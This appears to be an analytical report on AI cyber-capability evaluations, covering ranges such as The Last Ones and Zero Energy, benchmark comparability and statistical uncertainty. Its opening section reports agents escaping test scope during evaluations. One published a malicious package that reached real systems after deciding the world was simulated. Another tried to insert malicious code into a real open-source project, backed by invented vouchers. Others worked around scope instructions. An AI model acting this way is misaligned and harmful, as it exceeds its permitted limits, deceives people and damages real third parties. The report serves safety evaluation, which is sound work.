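- Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that everything was simulated and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems.
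- An unreleased research model realised that its target had no connection with the challenge and stopped, but only after breaking in.

Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better but says it needs more tests to be confident. Each model ran in only one scenario, so the difference could just as well come from the scenarios. Anthropic also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That is plausible for the early part of each run, when the model had little reason to doubt the prompt, but less so for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognising that its target was real.

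AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so these figures are not reliable estimates of how often each model does this.

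In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm but says several attempts came close to succeeding.

AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* cites reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably real. The agent still seems to have treated the developers as part of the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also acted outside the permitted scope in runs with correct instructions.

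Willison (2026) finds the attacks unsurprising, given that AISI had allowed open internet access and disabled the classifiers. Those choices made the attacks possible, but they applied to all 122 runs, and AISI found no such attacks in 112 of them. The model and what happened during each run therefore mattered as well.

### Scope, isolation and internet access

Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. This may be true of its own incidents, but OpenAI's agents had clear instructions and looked for ways around them. A stated scope can't replace a technical barrier, but it is still useful because it helps reviewers tell disobedience from misunderstanding.

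The barrier has to cover everything the agent can reach, including the test's infrastructure. OpenAI's agents communicated through part of that infrastructure, an internal service for installing software packages. When many agents run at once, evaluators need to isolate them from one another as well as from the outside. They also need to test the isolation before the first run, particularly if two organisations share responsibility for it. Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

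Monitoring during the run limits the damage when a barrier fails. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. Anthropic found its cases only in the later review, up to three months after they happened, and the two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. AISI and Anthropic now plan to monitor evaluations more closely.

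Impossible tasks are harder to eliminate. AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, which works for a range that people have built and can solve themselves. With real software, nobody may know whether a flaw is exploitable. A benchmark restricted to flaws that someone has already exploited would leave out cases where a very capable model could do something new. Evaluators could instead let the agent declare a task impossible, as EnIGMA's command for giving up does, and give credit when the agent is right. None of these organisations reports having tried this.

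Cutting off the internet may also make an agent's score understate what it could achieve outside the test. Human attackers download tools, read about newly published flaws and rent servers elsewhere. They may also deceive employees or plant code in software that their target uses. An agent in a sealed network can do none of this. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it.

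Evaluators can restore some of this without an open connection by installing the usual tools in advance, supplying saved copies of public documentation, or allowing connections only to a few approved addresses. AISI says it already uses such fine-grained controls in its other evaluations and will now require a reason before it grants internet access. But an approved service can give a model a way out of the test environment, as OpenAI's package service did. Deception is the hardest part to restore, because testing it safely requires volunteers or simulated employees.

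The more realistic a range is, the less an evaluator can rely on the agent to notice that it has left the range. Ranges imitate real companies, so an agent that reaches a real company by accident may have no obvious way to tell the difference. Mythos 5 even took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

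## What test scores say about real attacks

An agent that solves a test task has done only part of an attacker's work. The evaluator has already chosen the target, usually checked that it has a flaw, and given the agent a way to reach it. This makes the test easier than a real attack, but tests also leave out things that would help an attacker.

| Missing from most isolated tasks | Effect on the score, compared with a real attack |
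|---|---|
| Finding the vulnerable system among many others | Raises it |
| Doubt about whether a usable flaw exists | Raises it |
| Noise, such as harmless services and false leads | Raises it |
| Defenders and defensive software | Raises it |
| A cost for being detected | Raises it |
| Freedom to pick the weakest of many victims | Lowers it |
| Employees to deceive and stolen passwords to reuse | Lowers it |
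| A person who helps when the agent is stuck | Lowers it |

Nobody can convert a CTF percentage into a chance of breaking into a company, because the sizes of these effects are mostly unknown. For example, an attacker who will accept any victim can make up for a low success rate by trying many companies. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into any given company and a criminal group uses it against 100 of them, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, assuming the attempts are independent.

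### Finding the target

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent benefits from knowing where to look. The benchmark has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, plus eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. At the hardest level, the agent gets only the address of a web application or of the entry point to a network. For web applications, easier levels identify the vulnerable pages and then the type of flaw in each. For networks, they provide a map and then the specific known vulnerabilities.

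GPT-5.5, running in Codex, did best of the six systems. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks without hints, and 33.0% and 46.3% with more concrete hints. Even with those hints, the agent failed two thirds of the web tasks, so finding the flaw was not the only obstacle. Not all of the gain came from easier searching, because knowing the type of a flaw also helps the agent exploit it.

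The agents also found flaws that weren't on the list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular open-source program. A scorer that checks only for listed flaws gives no credit for such a discovery, even though it could help an attacker more than the intended solution.

### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones tests more of the search, because the agent has to explore a network of four subnets and about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network, and the range's builders deliberately put a 32-step attack path in it. The range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent faces no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

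AISI reported the first completed runs in April 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the results from May. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each model had ten runs.

| Model | Reported | Average steps | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 |
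| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 |

By the time of the Kimi K3 test, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, and the best of them did so in seven of ten runs. With so few runs, a difference such as three completions versus six could easily be due to chance.

Average steps and completed runs can rank models differently. Suppose one model stops at step 28 of a 32-step attack in every run, while another completes four of ten runs and stops at step 10 in the other six. The first model has the higher average (28 against 18.8), but it never steals the data. An attacker who can restart the agent would prefer the second model because it sometimes finishes.

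An average can also hide large differences between runs. Mythos Preview's three completed runs in April account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Claude Opus 4.6 did.

The two measures together give some information about where runs end. If every step succeeds with probability q and the first failure ends the run, then:

- chance of completing the range = q³²
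- average number of steps = q(1 − q³²) / (1 − q)

A completion rate of 10% requires a q of about 0.93, which gives an average of 12 steps. Kimi K3 averaged 17. Ten runs are too few to establish much, but a higher average is what one would expect if the steps are not equally hard and many runs end at a few difficult later steps.

Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. In the same evaluation, it attempted the 41 ExploitBench tasks and never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage in 20 tasks on average. Completing The Last Ones once therefore probably didn't require exploits that difficult. The range mainly tests whether an agent can find and combine planted weaknesses.

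Scores on isolated tasks don't reliably predict results on the range either. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 isolated tasks but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the range, The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the isolated tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than isolated tasks. AISI also didn't tune its set-up for these open models, which probably lowered their scores slightly.

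DeepSeek V4-Pro's low price only partly makes up for this. A run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5, so an attacker could run it about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

### Where agents get stuck

A step count doesn't explain why a run stopped. According to AISI, a model may lack the skill for one particular step, or it may be unable to carry out a long plan. Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, looked for the causes in two scenarios that require an agent to move between machines in a company network. They tried three levels of guidance:

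- An expert supplied an ordered list of subtasks.
- The model wrote its own list.
- The model had only the objective and what it could observe from its starting machine.

Five language models then read the full log of each selected run and voted on the main obstacle.

In the simpler scenario, when the models had the expert's list, the judges mostly attributed failures to badly constructed commands. When the models wrote their own lists, the judges attributed failures to planning for all four models in the main comparison, with at least four of five votes for each model. The agents often acted on unchecked assumptions. For example, an agent would assume that one account's password also worked for another, and when this failed, try a different tool instead of questioning the assumption.

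Even with the expert's list, no agent in the harder scenario reached the last three of the ten subtasks. All 20 judgments in the main comparison were that the agent had not meaningfully changed its approach after failing.

These diagnoses can't show how often each problem occurs, because Lohrasbi and colleagues analysed only the run with the most progress for each configuration. No human experts verified the judges' conclusions. The study also used older models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and newer ones may plan better.

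The scaffold itself caused some of the problems. After each action, a validator running on the same model as the agent decided whether the subtask was complete. It sometimes accepted the creation of a file as proof that an action had worked, and the agent then continued from a false premise. Depending on the setting, 72% to 100% of the judgments listed the validator or another part of the scaffold as a contributing cause.

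### Zero Energy

In April, AISI predicted that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the most capable models. It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and announced the results on 1 December 2026.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the simulated company, which does sensitive research and has no deliberately planted attack path. Its corporate, management and research systems have separate accounts and permissions, so an attacker who controls one doesn't automatically control another. The defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity on each machine.

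The agents started with a Kali Linux machine and a network connection but no login details. They had to gain administrative control of the research systems and prove it by recovering the main administrator's password hash.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

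An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one other run by GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The medians show what a typical run costs, but cost per success depends on the mean, which would be higher if a few runs were very expensive.

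The most important caveat is that the agents could skip the first step AISI had intended, which was to break into the externally reachable machines. A mistake in the router's configuration let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, which gave them direct access to protected services and to the servers that manage the accounts. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the evaluation began from "a position of assumed compromise". AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

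The runs therefore don't show whether the models could have broken in from outside. They are better evidence of what the models can do once inside, where they still had no login details or known path. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same starting position, its failures also show that the router mistake alone didn't make the range easy. Using the mistake wasn't cheating, because real networks have configuration errors too.

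Several other conditions made the range easier to attack than a well-run company network. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details because it didn't work well in the virtual machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security staff or AI system responded to alerts, even though a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours.

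In other ways, real companies are easier to attack. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines, and the agents had no internet access. Help Net Security reports AISI's view that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human operator could improve the results. Cloud services, which were also missing, could make a real company easier or harder to attack, since they give attackers other routes but often come with their own monitoring.

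Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But he warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Both judgments are reasonable, because many real networks are less securely configured than Zero Energy, and some have people monitoring them.

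According to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), AISI's researchers said the findings supported the conclusion that both models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. One way to meet it is to devise a new attack strategy against well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish. The runs are strong evidence that the models can devise new strategies, since the agents designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. They are weaker evidence that the models can carry out a whole attack, because the router mistake removed the first stage.

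### Current products with no planted flaw

Zero Energy is still a network that evaluators designed. Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses current off-the-shelf software and hardware. The agent gets an objective that the evaluators can verify, and must find a new vulnerability or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two models on the same 226 challenges.

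| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 15% (34) | 38% (86) |

The difficulty labels don't match the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the three lower levels, and GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. Challenges that human experts expect to be hard are evidently not always hard for a model, so the increase from 34 to 86 is more informative than the level at which a model begins to fail.

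The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own. Some challenges may have no solution, because nobody planted a flaw or prepared a route for the attack. If so, even a perfect attacker might score well below 100%, and a model that solved 38% of all challenges would have solved a larger share of the solvable ones. The two models can still be compared with each other, because they attempted the same challenges.

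GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test. One, in a widely used database system, let the model run commands on the server, including in the latest release. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such an attack, so a real attacker would have needed a second vulnerability to escape the sandbox. Even a test on current products can leave out a defence that ordinary users have.

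Irregular concludes that the model couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI states that Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems". The two statements are compatible if "fully hardened" means more than "well-protected", but each on its own could give readers quite a different impression of the model.

### The cost of being detected

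Irregular also tested the two models on a set of smaller tasks, some of which measure evasion, the ability to avoid detection. Average success rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra in simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It barely changed in evasion (51% and 52%). The set has only 22 tasks, so these figures are imprecise. If they hold more generally, tests without defenders overstate how much more dangerous the newer model is to a well-monitored company.

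A small risk of detection adds up over a long attack. Suppose each of 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stops the attack. The agent would have only a 19% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.95³²), and a model that completes 60% of its runs on an undefended range would complete about 12% with this risk added. But this calculation may underestimate the attacker's chances. An agent has no reason to be quiet on a range that doesn't penalize noise, and might behave more carefully on one that does. Real security teams also miss alerts or respond too late.

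Liu and colleagues included honeypots and defensive software in some of their ranges. The agents could alter their attacks to get past the software but also triggered honeypots and left warning signs. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes another test with defences, in which the consultancy Booz Allen compared 18 models. Only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion, taking full control of a defended network. The models worked without any supporting software, known as a scaffold, and some of the other 17 might have got further with a good one.

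### Agents beside professionals on a live network

Evaluators can also test models on real systems. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of its own research platform, and fixed several real problems. Because AISI's staff worked with the models, the exercise shows that models can help defenders, but it doesn't show what the models would have found alone.

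In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals and several agents search a university network of about 8,000 machines for vulnerabilities. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours and counted only the first ten hours of the longest agent runs. Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity and severity.

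The researchers also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model starts other agents for specific tasks and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding. They ran one version with GPT-5 and another with a mixture of models.

| Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixture of models | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 |
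| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better ARTEMIS version scored higher than nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, because it would still come third if only complexity or only the number of valid findings counted. But each agent ran only once, and the top professional had examined the network from outside before the test began.

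The study also shows that a CTF score may reveal little about performance on a live network. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference of about one task. On the university network, its score with ARTEMIS was more than two and a half times its score with CyAgent. CyAgent stopped after just under two hours, whereas ARTEMIS could summarise its progress, clear its context and continue. That ability has little chance to help on short tasks with one target.

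ARTEMIS missed some flaws that the professionals had found. Lin and colleagues tested the GPT-5 version on four of these with five levels of hints, with one run per level. It found each flaw at least once, and they conclude that it has more trouble noticing flaws than exploiting them. The results fit this conclusion only loosely. It found three flaws with the strongest hints, two at each of the next two levels, none with general information and one with only the machine's address. The flaw it found with only the address was a remote console that required no login, which it had missed with the strongest hint.

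Some differences between what ARTEMIS and the professionals found came from the interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical remote-control page, which ARTEMIS had trouble operating. Both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw in an old server that modern browsers would not load because its encryption was outdated. The professionals gave up on that server.

ARTEMIS also made more false reports. Of the GPT-5 version's submissions, 55% were valid, compared with 100% for most of the professionals. In one case, it reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page. A CTF scorer immediately rejects a wrong flag, but on a live network an attacker may waste hours on a false lead, and a company that uses an agent to test its security has to pay someone to check the reports.

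The GPT-5 version cost $18.21 an hour in model fees, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional. The agent's figure leaves out the cost of supervision. A researcher watched the agents at all times, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so neither the agents nor the professionals had to avoid detection.

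## When results from different studies can be compared

Two published scores can differ because of the models, the scaffolds, the tasks, the scoring or chance. Before crediting a difference to the model, a reader has to check that both studies used the same tasks, tools, hints, number of attempts, budget, safeguards and scoring. Before crediting it to the scaffold, a reader has to check that both studies used the same version of the same model, with the same tasks and limits.

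Most pairs of studies differ in both the model and the set-up. If S(m, e) is again the score of model m under elicitation e, the difference between two results has two parts:

S(m₁, e₁) − S(m₂, e₂) = [S(m₁, e₁) − S(m₁, e₂)] + [S(m₁, e₂) − S(m₂, e₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the set-up for model m₁. The second is the difference between the two models in set-up e₂. Two published scores give only the sum of the brackets, and separating them also requires the score of m₁ in e₂.

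Turtayev and colleagues provide such a result for InterCode-CTF. GPT-4o solved 81 of 85 tasks with their final agent, while GPT-4 solved 40 with the original one. But GPT-4o solved only 26 with the original agent. The new set-up, including its extra attempts and another model's plans, therefore added 55 tasks, while switching from GPT-4 to GPT-4o lowered the total by 14. Without the result for GPT-4o with the original agent, a reader could easily have credited the newer model with the 41-task improvement.

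### One benchmark name, two tests

In July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues measured a success rate of 76.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench. In October, *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reported 29.2% for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Both tests drew on Cybench but had little else in common. Kassianik and colleagues ran 39 whole challenges with up to $2.10 per attempt, while Mayoral-Vilches split 40 challenges into 171 subtasks and allowed one attempt of five steps at each.

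The step limit may not be the main reason for the low score. Five steps per subtask is about 21 per challenge, close to the 24 tool calls Opus 4.8 averaged in the other study. Refusals are another possible cause, since Mayoral-Vilches complains that frontier models often decline authorised security work. He also attributes the 5.3% score of another model, Kolibri-1, partly to how his scaffold reads answers.

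Mayoral-Vilches gave every model the same budget and says this makes his figures comparable, unlike the best-of-k (pass@k) figures that developers publish. He is right that the two kinds of figures shouldn't appear in the same chart, but a ranking made with one budget is valid only for that budget. His employer, Alias Robotics, makes alias3-max, the model that leads his table with 56.1%, which is a good reason to want an independent test with longer attempts.

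The scoring method can affect results just as much. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten vulnerable virtual machines. In preliminary tests, no agent obtained the final flag on any machine, so a score based on that flag would have been zero. The researchers instead divided each challenge into checkpoints, and the best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of these.

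One language model summarised each log, and a second model, the judge, used the summary to award the checkpoints. The researchers compared these awards with human ratings using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The best pair of models reached 0.72. With Grok 4.1 Fast writing the summaries, kappa was negative for every judge. Scores from two studies that use the same checkpoints but different judges may therefore not be comparable.

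### Four scores on InterCode-CTF

Turtayev and colleagues compare their result with three earlier ones. The two middle columns below show all four results recalculated for the full set of 100 tasks, with every excluded task counted as a failure in the first column and as a success in the second.

| Result | Published score | Exclusions fail | Exclusions succeed | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode | 40/100 (40%) | 40% | 40% | GPT-4 |
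| DeepMind | 24/81 (29%) | 24% | 43% | Gemini 1.0 |
| EnIGMA | 72/100 (72%) | 72% | 72% | Not stated |
| Turtayev and colleagues | 81/85 (95%) | 81% | 96% | GPT-4o, with plans by o1-preview |

If the 15 tasks that Turtayev and colleagues excluded are counted as failures, their lead over EnIGMA falls from 23 points to 9. This is harsh on them, because 12 of those tasks needed internet resources that were no longer available, so no agent could have solved them as intended. But EnIGMA's developers may have had the same problem and kept the tasks in their total.

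Comparing both agents on the 85 tasks alone would be fairer. EnIGMA solved 72 of 100 tasks, so it must have solved between 57 and 72 of the 85, or 67% to 85%. It therefore trails the other agent by 11 to 28 percentage points on those tasks. Turtayev and colleagues published task-by-task results for three of their agents. A matching list for EnIGMA would give the exact gap.

The exclusions also changed the mix of tasks. Three of the 15 excluded tasks were in binary exploitation, which left only one in that category. The improvement from 0% to 100% in binary exploitation therefore compares 0 of 4 with 1 of 1.

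The number of tasks in DeepMind's test is uncertain. Turtayev and colleagues give it as 81, but they write in their appendix that DeepMind excluded the same 15 tasks and seven more, which would leave 78. The score is about the same either way (24 of 81 is 30% and 24 of 78 is 31%), but anyone rerunning DeepMind's test would not know which tasks to include.

The results also come from different models. Turtayev and colleagues allowed five attempts per task but don't report how many the other three results allowed. They suggest that contamination may explain why OpenAI's models started from a higher level than Gemini. If so, the gap between DeepMind's result and the others is partly due to memorization.

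The comparison still shows that agents could solve many more of these tasks than the early results suggested, but it can't show that the plain scaffold is better than EnIGMA's. Testing that would require running both scaffolds with the same model, the same 85 tasks and the same number of attempts. Other InterCode-CTF percentages may be based on a total other than these, since Zhuo and colleagues used 91 tasks.

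### How precise a score is

A success rate from a few runs is only a rough estimate of the rate that many runs would give. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The method behind it produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For a proportion p from n independent runs, Wilson's formula gives:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

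The more familiar interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples. After zero successes in ten runs, its width is zero, as if ten failures proved that the model can never succeed. Wilson's interval for the same result runs from 0% to 28%.

AISI's first results on The Last Ones show how little ten runs can establish. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives two completed runs in ten for GPT-5.5 and three in ten for Claude Mythos Preview. The 95% intervals are:

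- 3 of 10: 11% to 60%
- 2 of 10: 6% to 51%

Either model could be the better one. If the true rates were 30% and 20%, AISI would need about 290 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At AISI's figure of about $85 per run with Claude Opus 4.5, this would cost nearly $25,000 per model.

In May, AISI reported higher counts of six for Mythos Preview and three for GPT-5.5. The Mythos count comes from a newer version, or checkpoint, with the same name, and AISI does not explain why GPT-5.5's count changed. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least as large as three against six would occur about 37% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs, while the earlier one had failed to complete it. A model's name is therefore not enough to identify what was tested, even when the developer has not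 changed the name.

### Runs are not tasks

The intervals above describe how often a model would complete The Last Ones if AISI kept repeating the test. They don't describe how it would do on other networks, because all ten runs used the same network. Repeating the test more times wouldn't change this.

The same problem affects benchmarks with many tasks and several attempts at each. An agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so each repeat adds less information than a new task would. If T is the number of tasks and m the number of attempts at each, the variance of the average score is approximately:

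B/T + W/(T × m)

B is the variance between the tasks' true success rates, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task reduce only the W term, so an evaluator who wants to know how the model would do on similar new tasks needs more tasks. If the evaluator only wants to know how it does on these tasks, the B term drops out and extra attempts are enough.

Kassianik and colleagues use a bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval that accounts for repeated attempts at the same challenge. They draw challenges at random from the 39, with repeats allowed, keep all three attempts at each one they draw, and recalculate the score many times. The spread of these scores gives the interval. For Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 74.4% in a run in June, the interval is 61.5% to 86.3%. Treating the 117 attempts as independent would have given 66% to 81%. The wider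 interval is about as wide as 47 independent attempts would give, so running each challenge three times was only slightly more informative than running it once.

Comparing two models on the same tasks can recover some precision, because a hard task lowers both scores. In the same study, GPT-5.5's interval is 87.2% to 99.2% and DeepSeek v4 Flash's is 76.9% to 94.9%. The two overlap, but the interval for their difference, 1.7 to 15.4 points, excludes zero. Overlapping intervals are thus weak evidence that two models are equal. Readers usually can't make this task-by-task comparison across studies, because both models must have attempted the same challenges.

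### One suite with several totals

Results from a single evaluator can also mean different things in different publications. Publications from 2026 give five different totals for AISI's hacking tasks, and only two of those totals cover the whole suite.

| Where the total appears | Tasks | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* | 95 | The whole suite |
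| AISI's comparison of open and closed models | 96 | The whole suite |
| The main result of that comparison | 70 | A subset that allows comparison with older models |
| *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* | 71 | The tasks in its analysis of token budgets |
| AISI's post on compute and human time | 78 | Tasks that at least one observed agent solved |

The last total, 78, leaves out every task that no agent solved, so it is not a valid denominator for a success rate.

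The mix of difficulty levels also matters. The 70-task subset has 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and only eight for experts. The Decoder reports results for only the expert tasks: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four percentages fit 105 attempts, which would be 21 expert tasks with five attempts each.

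If that inference is right, a model that solves everything except the expert tasks would score 89% on the 70-task subset and 78% on the 95-task suite. The 11-point difference would come entirely from the choice of tasks.

GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview would amount to three attempts out of 105, which The Decoder reports is within the margin of error. Treating the attempts as independent gives success rate intervals of 62% to 79% for GPT-5.5 and 59% to 77% for Mythos Preview. These intervals are too narrow for claims about expert tasks in general, because attempts at the same task may not be independent. If the model always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, repeated attempts would add no information, and GPT-5.5's interval would be 50% to 86%.

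In its earlier post on Mythos Preview, AISI reported a 73% success rate on expert tasks. Comparing that figure with GPT-5.5's 71.4% would rank Mythos first, but the later side-by-side comparison puts GPT-5.5 first. The side-by-side comparison is the safest choice because the evaluator is more likely to have kept the tasks and settings the same, though neither ranking has much support in this case.

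Budgets varied even within the earlier post. AISI gave models 2.5 million tokens for the two easier levels and 50 million for the two harder ones. On the easier levels, older models got ten attempts per task and newer ones got five. Such changes are often sensible, because old models gain little from a large budget and testing strong models on beginners' tasks is wasteful. But a chart that joins the results into one line needs a note explaining the changes.

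AISI first compared open and closed models on 70 tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so that it could compare the results with older ones. It then repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and each open model still matched the same closed models. Because the two comparisons agree, they support the conclusion better than either would alone.

### Shared frameworks and tuning for each model

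Evaluators can avoid many mismatches by using the same software. AISI publishes Inspect, a framework that runs the agent loop, provides tools, enforces limits and records each run. Kassianik and colleagues used Inspect's version of Cybench, so another team can load the same challenges and scorer.

Inspect also makes it easier to compare generations of models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's researchers ran one simple agent with three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. They had older hacking results from a very similar set-up, but left these out of their analyses of feedback and repeated submissions because they hadn't collected the results under the same controlled conditions. They also warn that their scores on the other benchmarks aren't directly comparable with published ones, because they used subsets of the tasks and larger budgets.

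However, studies that use the same framework can still differ in how they test models. Inspect's automatic compaction, which shortens an agent's history, first tries the model provider's own method and writes a summary if that fails. Kassianik and colleagues used this setting, so different models may have lost different information from their histories. AISI's researchers also used Inspect but chose summaries for every model.

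A common set-up may also suit some models better than others. A prompt can change the gap between two models as well as their scores, as it did for the two Gemini models in Project Naptime. Al-Kaswan and colleagues accept this risk and used one agent framework and one prompt for all ten models, because they considered this necessary for comparison and because building a separate system for each model was impractical. They argue that a common prompt keeps the relative comparison valid even if it changes the absolute scores. This is too optimistic given the Project Naptime result, and they themselves propose testing whether their ranking holds in other frameworks.

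Evaluators who publish both a standard and a tuned score for each model should also list the changes they made to tune each model and the time they spent. Readers can then see how much the tuning helped each model and whether one model received more of it than the others.

### A reporting table, tested on one study

The table below lists what a reader needs to know before comparing two scores. The right-hand column applies the list to the Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues.

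| Item | What to look for | Cybench tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Number of tasks, version, exclusions | 39 challenges; one model has results for only 114 of 117 runs |
| Model | Exact version, reasoning setting, date | Names and run dates; high reasoning for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 |
| Tools | Commands, installed software, internet access | Shell, Python and flag submission, in Inspect's containers |
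| Hints | Guidance beyond the task description | Inspect's "hard" variant, which readers have to look up |
| Attempts | Runs per task, and whether the score is an average or best-of-k | Average of three runs, with three submissions in each |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, turns, time and money; compaction | $2.10 per run for most models, $0.75 or $0.80 for two; compaction at 90% of the context window |
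| Safeguards | Refusals, classifiers, type of account | Refusals count as failures; account status changed for GPT-5.6 |
| Scoring | Success signal, partial credit, technical errors | Correct flag anywhere in the answer; provider errors count as failures |
| Uncertainty | Interval, and whether it allows for repeated tasks | Bootstrap over challenges, for some models only |
| Validity | Checks for contamination and cheating | A test without tools for the defensive questions, none reported for Cybench |

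The study does well on most rows, and these details affect how to interpret several of its scores. DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 43.9% and DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 86.4%, but Pro had a limit of $0.75 and Flash had $2.10. Flash's score under the $0.80 limit, 76.1%, is a fairer comparison. That still leaves a gap of 32.2 percentage points, so the budget explains only part of the difference.

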